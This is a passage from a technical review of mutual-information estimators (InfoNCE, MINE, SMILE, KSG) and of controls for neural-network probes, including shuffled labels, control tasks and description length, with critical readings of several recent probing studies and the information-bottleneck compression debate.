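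A separate problem is that nearest neighbors are far away in high dimensions. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly over a 10-dimensional cube, a box that holds five of them covers about 59% of the range in every dimension. In 20 dimensions it covers 77%, and shrinking it to 10% would take 5 × 10²⁰ samples. Nearest-neighbor estimators can't detect dependence on a scale finer than the box. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit at around ten dimensions, counting X and Y together. They also tested KSG on two 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information. Its estimates were between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on k and the sample size, and extrapolating to infinite data did not recover the correct value.

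### Training a critic

Neural estimators replace distances with a critic network that gives each pair (x, y) a score T(x, y). The analyst trains the network to score true pairs, such as an image and the activation it produced, higher than mismatched ones. Up to a constant, the ideal score is ln[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], the log of how many times more often the pair occurs than it would if X and Y were independent. Mutual information is the average of this log ratio over true pairs.

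*InfoNCE*, the most widely used version, sets the critic a matching task. The analyst draws a batch of B true pairs, and the critic scores each x against all B values of y. The estimate is

Î = average over i of ln { exp T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / [(1/B) Σⱼ exp T(xᵢ,yⱼ)] }.

The numerator is also one of the B terms in the sum, so the fraction can't exceed B and the estimate can't exceed ln B nats. With the common batch size of 128, the ceiling is 7 bits. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) describes InfoNCE as ln B minus the cross-entropy of a classifier that has to pick the true partner out of B candidates. If the critic always gave the true partner a probability of one half, the estimate would be 7 − 1 = 6 bits. A probe's score in bits is calculated the same way, except that the label here is which of the 128 candidates is the true partner.

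The ceiling matters in practice for images, which can share far more than 7 bits. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) describes two workarounds, larger batches and a stored pool of mismatched samples. Both raise the ceiling slowly because each extra bit requires twice as many candidates, consistent with the logarithmic limit on guaranteed bounds that McAllester and Stratos derived.

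*MINE* avoids the ceiling with a different formula:

Î = average of T over true pairs − ln(average of exp T over mismatched pairs).

Its second average is unreliable because a few rare pairs with very high scores can account for most of it. Suppose X is one of 1,024 equally likely symbols and Y is a copy of it, so the true information is 10 bits. For the ideal critic, exp T is 1,024 when the symbols match and zero when they do not, and its average over randomly paired symbols is 1. But a sample of 100 random pairs has a 91% chance of containing no match. The sample average is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the estimate is infinite.

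Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, showed that this instability is general. Even with a perfect critic and many mismatched pairs, MINE's variance is at least about (exp I − 1)/n, where n is the number of mismatched pairs and I is the true information in nats. A standard deviation of 0.1 nats requires at least 1,500 mismatched pairs if the true information is 4 bits, and about 100 million if it is 20 bits. MINE is also biased upward, because the logarithm of a noisy average is too low on average and the formula subtracts it.

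Song and Ermon's own estimator, *SMILE*, clips every score in the second term to between −τ and τ, where τ is often 5. This reduces the influence of the rare pairs. But the first term is not clipped, so a critic can keep raising its scores for true pairs while the second term never exceeds τ. SMILE is therefore no longer a lower bound on mutual information and can badly overestimate it.

Whether InfoNCE, MINE or SMILE is most accurate depends on the data. In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024), all three had typical errors of about 0.35 bits on Gaussian data with 2 bits of true mutual information. At 10 bits, InfoNCE was off by 4.3 bits, MINE by 1.4 and SMILE by 1.3. On images with a large amount of true mutual information, MINE did better than SMILE.

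Song and Ermon also devised tests that do not require a known answer, and no method passed all of them. In one test, the estimated information between two independent images and the top rows of both should be twice the estimate for one image and its top rows. The estimates passed when only a few rows were used. When the rows covered most of the image, InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all gave about the same value for two images as for one. An alternative that fits probability models to the images passed this test almost perfectly, but it failed when there was little or no information to find.

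### When to stop training

Most tests of neural estimators use a fresh batch of simulated data at every training step, so the critic never trains on the same pair twice and cannot memorize the data. Researchers with a fixed set of recordings have to reuse them, and Abdelaleem and colleagues studied how the estimators behave in that case.

The main test started from ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, each pair sharing 0.4 bits, for a total of 4 bits. A fixed random network turned the ten X variables into 500 numbers, and another did the same for Y. This mixing hides the relationship from linear methods but destroys almost none of the information, because 500 outputs are more than enough to recover ten inputs. So D is 500 for each side, the latent dimension is 10, and the right answer is 4 bits.

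They trained critics on 256 pairs and on 16,384 pairs, and after every epoch (one pass through the data) they computed the estimate on the training pairs and on a separate test batch. The training estimate started below the true value of 4 bits and rose past it, reaching the 7-bit ceiling for InfoNCE. The curve had no visible feature at the point where it passed the true value. The test estimate rose for a while, then fell below zero. High-dimensional probes commonly behave this way. Given enough training, a critic can match every training pair from memory, whether or not X and Y are related.

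Abdelaleem and colleagues' solution is to stop training at the epoch where the test estimate peaks and report the *training* estimate from that epoch. Reporting a training estimate goes against normal practice in machine learning. They reason that longer training lets the critic resolve finer detail, but that after the test peak the critic is fitting noise because the data can't support any finer detail. The test estimate at the peak tends to be too low, however, because the critic is tuned to a different sample. In their experiments, the training estimate from the same epoch was closer to the truth.

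The argument for this is incomplete, as they acknowledge. They show that, under certain assumptions, the test value is on average no higher than the training value, but this does not establish that the training value is right, or even that it errs in a known direction. With InfoNCE, a fixed critic scored on new pairs gives a valid lower bound on average, and a researcher who needs a lower bound should report that score instead. The peak of the test curve is not quite a valid bound, because it is the best of up to 100 scores on the same 128 test pairs. Scoring the critic chosen at the peak on a third set of pairs would give one.

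The stopping rule seems to protect against large false positives. When there were too few samples for the critic to detect any relationship, the reported values stayed near zero. This makes sense because a critic that learns nothing generalizable gets its best test score near the start of training, before the training estimate has risen much.

### Subsampling and extrapolation

The rest of the protocol checks whether the estimate depends on the amount of data. It uses a *separable* critic, in which one network condenses x into a short list of numbers, another does the same for y, and the score is the dot product of the two lists. The analyst starts with one number in each list and adds more until the estimate stops rising.

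The analyst then splits the data into two equal pieces, then three, and so on up to ten, and trains a new critic on each piece. As in Li and colleagues' correction, the analyst fits a straight line to the average estimates, but here plots them against the number of pieces and extends the line to zero pieces to get the infinite-data value. If the points curve too much, the analyst drops the splits with the smallest pieces and refits the line. If the points still curve too much with only five splits left, the protocol returns no estimate.

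With 256 pairs, each made up of two sets of 500 numbers, this procedure gave 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. This is a notable result with only about one sample for every four measurements. The procedure also used 128 test pairs, for a total of 384. Abdelaleem and colleagues ran several other recent methods on the same task.

| Method | 256 pairs (bits) | 16,384 pairs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE with the full protocol | 4.1 ± 0.2 | 3.7 ± 0.1 |
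| GAN-DIME, which learns the probability ratio directly | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| LMI, which compresses X and Y before estimating | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| Nearest neighbors along curved surfaces | – | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| MINDE, based on diffusion models | failed | 131 and 412 |

LMI is the method proposed in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*. The protocol's developers ran the comparison on a task they designed, and the developers of rival methods might have tuned those methods better. But the 131-bit estimate in the last row is more than thirty times the true value, which is hard to explain by poor tuning.

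In the first row, the estimate moved further from the true value of 4 bits with 64 times as much data, and its error bar no longer came close to including that value. The error bar reflects only scatter around the fitted line, not bias.

At 8 bits of true information, InfoNCE reached its upper limit, and SMILE overestimated more and more as the sample grew. Abdelaleem and colleagues corrected SMILE's overestimation with a critic that represents each input as a probability distribution instead of a single point, with a penalty for distributions that are too narrow. This makes individual samples harder to memorize. With this critic, SMILE's estimates stayed close to 8 bits from a few hundred samples on.

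### Latent dimension sets the number of samples

To find out why 256 pairs sufficed in 500 dimensions, Abdelaleem and colleagues varied the number of latent variables that carried the information, while keeping D at 500 and the true information at 4 bits.

| Latent dimension | Information per latent pair (bits) | Correlation within a pair | Result with InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.65 | Close to 4 bits from a few hundred samples |
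| 100 | 0.04 | 0.23 | Only part of the information, even with the largest samples |
| 500 | 0.008 | 0.11 | Far below 4 bits, even with the largest samples |

The largest samples had on the order of 100,000 pairs (the biggest run in the notes on computing time had about 65,000). The same estimator went from nearly perfect to useless on data of the same width and total information.

The experiment increases the number of latent variables while keeping the total information fixed, so each pair becomes more weakly correlated. Abdelaleem and colleagues account for both changes with a calculation for Gaussian variables, in which the number of samples needed just to detect a relationship grows roughly as the square of the latent dimension divided by the total information. By that rule, going from 100 to 500 latent dimensions takes 25 times as many samples, and an accurate estimate takes even more.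 If the 500 latent pairs each carried 0.4 bits, they would be easier to detect, but the total would be 200 bits, far above the InfoNCE ceiling.

The rule applies to Gaussian latent variables and has not been proved for other data. The results of the experiments with random networks matched it fairly well, including its prediction that detection depends on the latent dimension and not on D.

### Images that share only a label

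Pairs of images that have only their class in common provide a more realistic test. Abdelaleem and colleagues used noisy MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. They paired a rotated and rescaled digit with a different example of the same digit overlaid with random noise. With ten equally common digits, the two images share at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and they share less if the noise makes some digits unreadable. From 16,384 pairs, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, and the error may be smaller than the 0.19-bit gap from the upper limit. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, the estimates were too low.

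Estimation was harder for the small color photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. With a critic trained from scratch, the estimates were still rising at 50,000 samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues then put a frozen, pretrained image classifier, ResNet-20, in front of the critic and trained only a small network on top. With this setup, the estimates leveled off quickly, at about 3 bits for CIFAR-10 and 4 bits for CIFAR-100, and hardly depended on the number of samples.

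This supports the idea that a good compressed representation reduces the need for data. But the pretrained weights came from classifiers trained on CIFAR itself, so the frozen network had already learned to extract the class, which is exactly what the two pictures share. The small sample sizes don't count the labeled pictures used in that training.

By the data-processing inequality, the plateaus are a lower bound on the information that the pictures share, because the frozen network can only lose information about the class. Abdelaleem and colleagues instead treat them as an upper bound. For CIFAR-100, they suggest that the plateau is 4 bits rather than the possible 6.64 because many classes look alike. It could also be because ResNet-20 is a small network that confuses classes a better one would separate.

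### Errors that the checks miss

The protocol often failed to detect when its estimates were wrong on a standard set of 40 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 samples and at most 50 dimensions per variable, although detecting such failures is its main advertised advantage. Its estimates still matched or beat those of plain InfoNCE on most of the data sets. For example, when two sets of 50 Gaussian variables shared 1.62 nats, the protocol gave 1.60 ± 0.03 and plain InfoNCE gave 1.4.

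On one data set, three variables on each side were twisted into spirals and shared 1.02 nats. The protocol gave 0.69 ± 0.04, and the points lay close enough to a straight line to pass its linearity check. The critic, with layers of 16 units, was too small and missed the same third of the information at every sample size. Extrapolation cannot detect an error that does not change with N. With 256 units per layer, the estimate rose to 0.99 ± 0.05. On a similar data set with five variables on each side, the larger critic gave an accurate estimate of 1.04 ± 0.08, but it failed the check.

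The straight-line test also passed GAN-DIME's estimate of 1.1 bits from 256 pairs, although the true value was 4 bits. In response, Abdelaleem and colleagues added a check for points that lie systematically to one side of the line. This check is sensible, but they added it after seeing the test fail on data whose true value they knew. They acknowledge as a limitation that an estimate can be unreliable even when the line looks straight.

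The protocol is most vulnerable when the latent dimension is unknown, as it is for real activations. It tests for latent dimension by lengthening the critic's lists until the estimate levels off. The estimate can level off because the lists have captured every latent variable, or because the remaining ones are too weak to detect with the available samples. Suppose ten latent pairs share 0.4 bits each and another 400 pairs share 0.01 bits each, for a total of 8 bits. A few thousand samples would probably reveal none of the 4 bits shared by the weak pairs, so the protocol could report a stable 4 bits.

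## Experiments with shuffled and control labels on network probes

Researchers can test whether a probe's score is inflated by replacing the labels with random ones. Activations carry no information about random labels, so any average score above chance is inflation. Real labels don't allow this check because nobody knows how much information a real network's activations carry about them, whereas the right answer is known for an estimator on simulated data. Experiments with random labels show that training accuracy can be so inflated that it is useless as evidence of information about the label. Held-out accuracy falls to chance on average, although single scores vary and the best of many layers can look better than chance.

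### 48 prompts and 200 shuffles

Frank's probes separated politically sensitive prompts from controls with 100% training accuracy at every layer tested in nine language models. For Qwen3-8B, Frank also shuffled the labels 200 times and refitted the probe each time. From the third layer on, the probes reached 100% training accuracy on the shuffled labels too. Cover's theorem predicts this for 48 points in general position in 4,096 dimensions. The earliest layers may be an exception because every activation comes from a prompt's last token. Before the network has mixed in much of the preceding text, two prompts that end in the same token have almost the same activation.

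On held-out prompts, however, probes scored about 50% with shuffled labels and between 73% and 100% with the true labels, depending on the model, in six-fold cross-validation. Only these held-out scores show that the activations carry information about the political label.

Frank also trained probes on three pairs of everyday subjects, including food against technology, with eight prompts on each. These probes also reached 100% training accuracy. Frank calls them "null probes", but they are not a null in the statistical sense, because prompts about food differ from prompts about technology. A probe with unlimited data would separate them too, so the 100% is not evidence of overfitting. It shows only that a perfect score is not specific to politics, and so can't be evidence of a special political mechanism. The shuffled labels show that the probe can fit anything. It would be more useful to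 score the food probe on held-out prompts, since a high score there would mean that the network distinguishes ordinary subjects just as reliably as political ones.

In the harder test, where the probe classified a topic absent from its training set, the eight models scored between 93.8% and 100%. These scores reflect very few errors. Frank describes test folds of two to eight prompts, but the listed sizes add up to 24 prompts instead of 48, and the reported percentages fit folds twice as large. For example, the 88% for Xinjiang in Qwen3-8B matches seven correct out of eight, and the 94% for Tiananmen in Qwen2.5-7B matches fifteen out of sixteen. If the folds were that large, three models made no errors, three made one each, and the other two made about four each.

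GLM-Z1 scored 100% and the related GLM-4 scored 94.8%. Frank concludes from this one comparison that training a model to reason sharpens its political encoding. The difference is four errors, all made by GLM-4. If each error were equally likely to occur in either model, all four would occur in the same model one time in eight.

Frank also chose each model's best layer after seeing the cross-validated scores of about twelve layers, and as a check averaged the scores over a fixed band of middle and late layers. For six models the average was within 6 percentage points of the best layer's score, but GLM-4 fell from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini from 99.0% to 83.3%. This is a single-author study with one set of 48 prompts, so the exact percentages matter less than the contrast between training and held-out accuracy.

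### Permutation p-values

An average of 50% for shuffled labels doesn't establish how unusual a score of 73% is. For that, the analyst needs the individual shuffled scores. If b of M shuffles score at least as high as the true labels, the permutation p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(M + 1).

The p-value formula adds one to the numerator and denominator because the true labeling is one of the possible labelings. For Frank's training accuracy, all 200 shuffles tie with the true labels, so p = 201/201 = 1. If no shuffle reached the held-out score of the true labels, p would be 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest value that 200 shuffles can give.

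With 48 test predictions, the highest of 200 shuffled scores would be about 70% if the predictions were independent guesses. The weakest model's 73% is not far above that, and overlap between training folds can widen the spread of shuffled scores.

The shuffle must also match the claim. Shuffling labels at random tests whether the activations carry any information about the label, but Frank claims that the models represent political sensitivity in general, not just six separate subjects. An analyst could test this by swapping "sensitive" and "control" for a whole topic at a time. Each topic would remain as easy to separate from its own controls as before, but any direction shared by all the topics would disappear. Six topics allow 64 such labelings, and reversing all six gives the same accuracy as reversing none, so even a perfect score can't give a p-value lower than 2/64, or about 3%. Lowering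 that limit would require adding topics rather than more prompts about the same six.

### Mean, spread and maximum in larger experiments

Four other studies shuffled labels with larger samples. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, gave language models a question and five documents. Their probes predicted whether the documents answered the question, left it unanswered or contradicted each other. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied models that accept pictures and text, and probed whether the picture was real or completely black. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to tell correct medical answers from wrong ones. Zare (2026), in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, examined networks trained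 on EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. One probe predicted which of two datasets a recording came from.

Two of the studies report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it is 0.5 at chance and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Study | Samples scored | Chance | Shuffled or random labels | True labels |
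|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huq and colleagues, accuracy | 1,435 | 0.333 | Average 0.332, standard deviation 0.013 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Hong and Quan, accuracy | 1,000 with random labels, 2,000 with true ones | 0.5 | Averages over layers 0.478 to 0.486, highest layer 0.530 | At least 0.99 at the best layer |
| Mishra and colleagues, AUROC | 200 | 0.5 | Average over layers 0.488 | 0.733 to 0.802 at the best layer |
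| Zare, AUROC | 1,275 | 0.5 | Averages 0.488 to 0.506 | 1.000 |

Held-out scoring kept all of the averages close to chance, although most of these probes could have fitted random labels to a large extent. Huq and colleagues had about 5,000 training samples in 4,096 dimensions, or fewer than two samples per dimension, so a linear probe could fit nearly any labeling perfectly. Hong and Quan first reduced each activation to 128 dimensions, which left about six training samples per dimension. Training accuracy would still be about 67% by the least-squares formula for random labels.

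The spread of the shuffled scores depends mainly on the size of the test set. Scores from independent guesses among three labels would have a standard deviation of 0.012 over 1,435 samples, almost exactly what Huq and colleagues found across 13 models.

Hong and Quan used only one random labeling, with the same seed, across 104 layers in three models. Individual layers scored between 0.449 and 0.530, and the average was below 0.5 in all three models. These low averages need not reflect a bias, because one slightly unfavorable labeling can lower the scores of many similar layers at once, and averaging over the layers doesn't remove the error. A single shuffle also can't give a p-value below ½. The control is convincing here only because 0.99 is so far outside any plausible spread.

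For the medical probes, the table's comparison of true and shuffled labels is uneven. The true-label score is the maximum over layers, chosen on the same 200 held-out statements used to compute it, while the shuffled score is an average over layers. With 100 correct and 100 wrong statements, scores unrelated to correctness have AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the best of 16 independent layers would average about 0.57 even if none carried any information. The true-label scores are well above that, at 0.733 or higher, so selection can't explain the result. But if a probe scored 0.58 at its best layer, comparing it with the shuffled average of 0.488 would be badly misleading. The only fair comparison would be with the best-layer scores from many shuffles.

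### Samples that share a label

A shuffle that treats related samples as independent makes the null distribution too narrow. Zare's 13,170 four-second segments came from recordings of 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 29 healthy people. Zare shuffled the diagnoses between people, so that all of a person's segments shared one label. If Zare had shuffled the labels segment by segment, chance accuracies would have had a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, as for 13,170 independent guesses. But the diagnosis varies only between the 65 people, and 65 independent guesses have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

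For seizure detection, every patient contributed segments with and without a seizure, so Zare shuffled the labels within each patient. This preserves each patient's proportion of seizure labels, and differences between patients can't raise or lower the probe's performance.

The same issue also affects Zare's comparison of 36 people with Alzheimer's disease and 23 with frontotemporal dementia. With one score per person, chance AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so an AUROC must exceed roughly 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. The five EEG networks had AUROCs between 0.611 and 0.767, so at least one would probably not be significant, despite the more than 11,000 segments.

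Related samples can also push a score far below chance. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Hong and Quan's probe told black pictures from real ones with an accuracy of 0.19, well below the chance level of 0.5, though they describe it as starting at chance. The likely cause is that each question occurs twice, once with each kind of picture. This model adds visual information to the text only after the first few layers, so the two activations are identical until then. If one is in the test fold and the other in the training set, the probe has learned the opposite label for the same activation. Hong and Quan's random-label control used only the real pictures, so it had no such pairs and couldn't reveal the problem.

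### Control tasks

A shuffled-label null shows what a probe scores when there is nothing to learn, but not whether a high score came from memorizing something simpler than the property of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure such memorization for properties of words.

Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a text one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each distinct word and used it every time the word occurred. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. The probability of drawing each tag matched its frequency among the real tags.

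Unlike shuffled labels, these random tags can be predicted on held-out text. If the training text contains "run", a probe can learn its arbitrary tag and apply it whenever "run" occurs in a new sentence. The highest possible accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus some lucky guesses on the rest. If each occurrence of "run" got its own random tag instead, a probe could not use the training text to predict the tag of the next occurrence. By design, the control task has related samples on both sides of the split. Splitting by word, so that no test word occurs in the training text, would reduce accuracy to chance.

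Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language network, with 39,832 sentences. The second task in the table is to find the word that each word depends on grammatically; a subject, for example, depends on its verb. The control task randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

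| Task and probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependence, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

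On real parts of speech, the accuracy of the linear probe and the network with 1,000 hidden units differs by only 0.1 points. But the network can also memorize arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units left accuracy on real parts of speech almost unchanged. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, hardly helped.

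These probes had far more training words than dimensions, so undersampling in the usual sense does not explain the memorization. When a tag depends only on the word, each distinct word provides only one independent example, however long the text.

Selectivity can change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe's accuracy suggests that ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech slightly better than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang propose that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from word identity, which is easier to read there. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 96.3%, almost as high as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points.

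This remains a hypothesis, because a probe that can memorize words may not do so on the real task. Control accuracy also depends on how clearly the layer represents word identity, so selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang intend selectivity to supplement accuracy, and they offer some evidence that linear and more flexible probes behave differently. Their more flexible probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe more often tagged it correctly as singular. They suspect that the flexible probe combined separate cues for a name and a plural ending.

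Choosing a probe for its selectivity is also open to an objection in principle. The most accurate probe on new data gives the tightest lower bound on the information in the activations, so a restricted probe can miss some of it. In Hewitt and Liang's results, adding hidden layers to the probe did improve the prediction of grammatical dependence. The most accurate probe is therefore the better choice for measuring how much information is present, but a probe that can't compute or memorize a property on its own is better for testing whether the network has already computed it.

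Control tasks also require items that recur. Each of Frank's 48 prompts occurs only once, so assigning each a random label would be the same as shuffling the labels.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, a short message is enough.

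The *online code* sends the labels in blocks:

1. The sender transmits the first N₁ labels directly, which takes log₂ c bits for each if there are c possible labels.
2. Both people train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender transmits the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave a probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits.
4. Both people retrain the probe on all labels sent so far, and continue until no labels are left.

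The total length is

L = N₁ log₂ c + Σ log₂(1/p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier blocks)),

where the sum covers every label after the first block. Each block is held-out data for the probe that encodes it, so fitting chance patterns makes the message longer. The sum is also the area under a learning curve of log loss, which is how the method counts samples. A probe that needs many samples sends many labels at a high price before it becomes accurate.

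The two Gaussian classes with d = 3 show how this differs from accuracy. In the table, the first block has 100 labels and each later block doubles the number sent, up to 12,800. The probes use the difference between the class means and have perfectly adjusted confidence.

| How the labels are sent | Accuracy after 12,800 samples | Message length (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, without a probe | – | 12,800 |
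| Probe on 4,096 equally noisy dimensions | 92% | about 5,300 |
| Probe on 100 effective dimensions | 93% | about 3,200 |
| Best possible probe, known in advance | 93% | about 3,100 |

The two trained probes end up almost equally accurate, but the one with 4,096 dimensions needs about 2,000 more bits. Most of the extra bits encode labels sent while the probe was still inaccurate. With shuffled labels, no probe would make the message shorter on average than sending the labels directly, and an overconfident one would make it longer.

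A control task has a long description for a different reason. Each distinct word has its own random tag, so the sender must transmit a new tag whenever a new word appears, whereas real parts of speech follow rules that also apply to new words. A flexible probe can therefore have similar accuracies on the two tasks even when the message lengths differ greatly. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, training on fewer sentences made part-of-speech probes more selective, which also suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the control.

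The message length still depends on the probe family, its training settings, the order of the samples and the size of the blocks. Researchers can average over several orders and report these choices, but the result still describes only one way of reading the activations. The length also includes the extra bits needed while the probe is learning, so it understates how much information a fully trained probe could extract. With only 48 prompts, the probe can save few bits. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, the message would be less than one bit shorter than sending the 48 labels directly.

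### Which claim each control supports

The controls address different explanations for a high score, and a probe can pass one while failing another.

| Control | What it can help establish |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels, scored on training data | Whether the probe can fit labels that mean nothing |
| Shuffled labels, scored on held-out data | That the activations carry information about the true label |
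| Another real contrast, such as food against technology | Whether a score is specific to the property of interest |
| Held-out topics or datasets | That the probe's boundary applies beyond its training material |
| Control task | How much of the score memorized words could explain |
| Description length | How many labeled samples the probe needs |
| Untrained network | Whether the network's training added anything |
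| Removing the probed direction | Whether the network's output depends on it |

Hong and Quan use their random labels to answer the objection that a probe might separate any two kinds of input. But randomly dividing real pictures produces two groups of the same kind. Comparing different kinds of input, such as food and technology, addresses the objection. For pictures, the comparison might be between indoor and outdoor scenes.

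Zare's dataset probe shows that a perfect held-out score may mean little. All five EEG networks separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 1.000, even after a reduction to 50 dimensions. Shuffling the labels reduced the score to chance, so the activations do contain information about the dataset. But the datasets differ in population, equipment, diagnoses and filtering, and the score doesn't reveal which of these differences the probe uses. On one of the datasets, the same networks distinguished healthy people from those with mild impairment or dementia with AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.677, while simple measurements of the EEG signal reached 0.734. In a separate comparison, an untrained copy of one network scored 0.667 and the trained version scored 0.570.

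Mishra and colleagues also applied the medical probes, without retraining, to questions from another medical exam, and the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the style of the training exam made no difference. On a different set of medical questions, the AUROC fell less, by 0.12 on average. The shuffled-label control had correctly shown that the probes used information about correctness in the first exam, but it couldn't show that the same boundary would identify correct answers elsewhere.

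Huq and colleagues added a control for wording by training a classifier on word frequencies alone. It scored 0.356, barely above chance, so word choice in the documents can't easily explain their probes' accuracy.

Frank also removed the political direction from the activations while the model was generating an answer. In Qwen3-8B this ended the refusals, but the model then often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank reports that the three other models gave accurate answers after the same intervention. However, accurate answers rose only from 47% to 53% of 32 responses, a difference of two responses, and these models had refused only two to five of 48 prompts before the intervention. Removing unrelated directions changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points in any model. The intervention is therefore better evidence of an effect on behavior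 in Qwen3-8B than in the others.

Frank also compared the political direction with a direction for refusing harmful requests, using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For one model, Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 when the refusal direction came from eight pairs of prompts and 0.06 when it came from 120. Frank attributes the 0.83 to noise and recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs. But when Frank repeatedly drew eight pairs from the larger set, the 95% interval for Yi was only 0.10 wide. The small number of prompts therefore can't explain the 0.83 by itself, and the original eight pairs probably also differed from the larger set in content.

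## Mutual information measured inside artificial networks

An information estimate from a network's activations can be wrong for three unrelated reasons. The true value may be infinite or a constant that training cannot change, the result may depend mainly on how finely the analyst bins the activations, or there may be too few samples. More data can fix only the last problem. A dispute over whether networks "compress" their inputs during training had little to do with sample size, although some later information estimates depend heavily on it.

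### Infinite and constant values

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explains why we then learn little about a layer from the mutual information between the input and the layer's activation. If the inputs vary continuously, the activation can preserve them to unlimited precision, and the mutual information is infinite. If the inputs come from a finite data set and the units use a strictly increasing function such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different activations, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the data set. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, that is 12 bits in every hidden layer, both before and after training.

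Information about a label is constant for the same reason. If every input has one correct label, so does every distinct activation. Even a layer with random weights then carries the full 1 bit about a balanced yes/no label. ReLU units are an exception because they replace negative numbers with zero. If two inputs set every unit in a layer to zero, their activations are identical in that layer and every later one.

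Binning turns these infinite or constant values into finite numbers that change during training. Goldfeld and colleagues give the example of a single tanh unit with the inputs −3, −1, 1 and 3. If the unit's output range is divided into 30 equal bins, a weight of 0.1 gives outputs of about ±0.10 and ±0.29, which fall into four different bins, so the estimate is 2 bits. A weight of 3 gives outputs of about ±0.995 and ±1.000, which fall into only two bins, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. The true value is 2 bits in both cases because the four outputs still differ.

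### The dispute over compression

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that training has two phases, fitting and then compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, describe the experiment. The network had hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units and learned to assign a yes/no label to 12-bit inputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's range into 30 bins and computed plug-in estimates throughout training. Information about the label rose during fitting, and information about the input slowly fell during compression. They proposed that compression helps a network perform well on new data.

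In 2018, Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with ReLU units and 100 bins and found no compression. They attributed the original result to tanh units saturating, with more and more outputs close to −1 or 1, as in the single-unit example. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that their critics had estimated the information incorrectly, and presented a ReLU network that did compress.

Goldfeld and colleagues argued that the binned estimates were measuring clustering, not information. The true value for a tanh network cannot fall, so any fall in the estimate must be an error. The estimate falls when the network moves activations from the same class closer together, because more of them then share a bin.

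Adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit of a network makes the true information finite, because activations that are close together become hard to tell apart. In networks with this noise, the information rose and fell with the degree of clustering. Moderate noise hardly affected performance on handwritten digits, with 51 validation errors compared with 50 without noise.

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, instead criticized the bins used for ReLU networks. Saxe and colleagues had divided a single range into bins, up to the largest activation in any layer at any stage of training. The largest activation can differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and stages. With 100 bins, all the activations in a layer with a maximum at the low end would fall into the first bin, and the layer would appear to carry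 no information.

One group chose new bin boundaries for each layer at each stage of training, so that every bin contained the same number of distinct activation values. Across 50 random initializations, some ReLU networks then showed compression and others did not, and the average showed no clear fitting or compression phase. A penalty on large weights produced compression in ReLU networks. Only compression in the output layer correlated with performance on new data.

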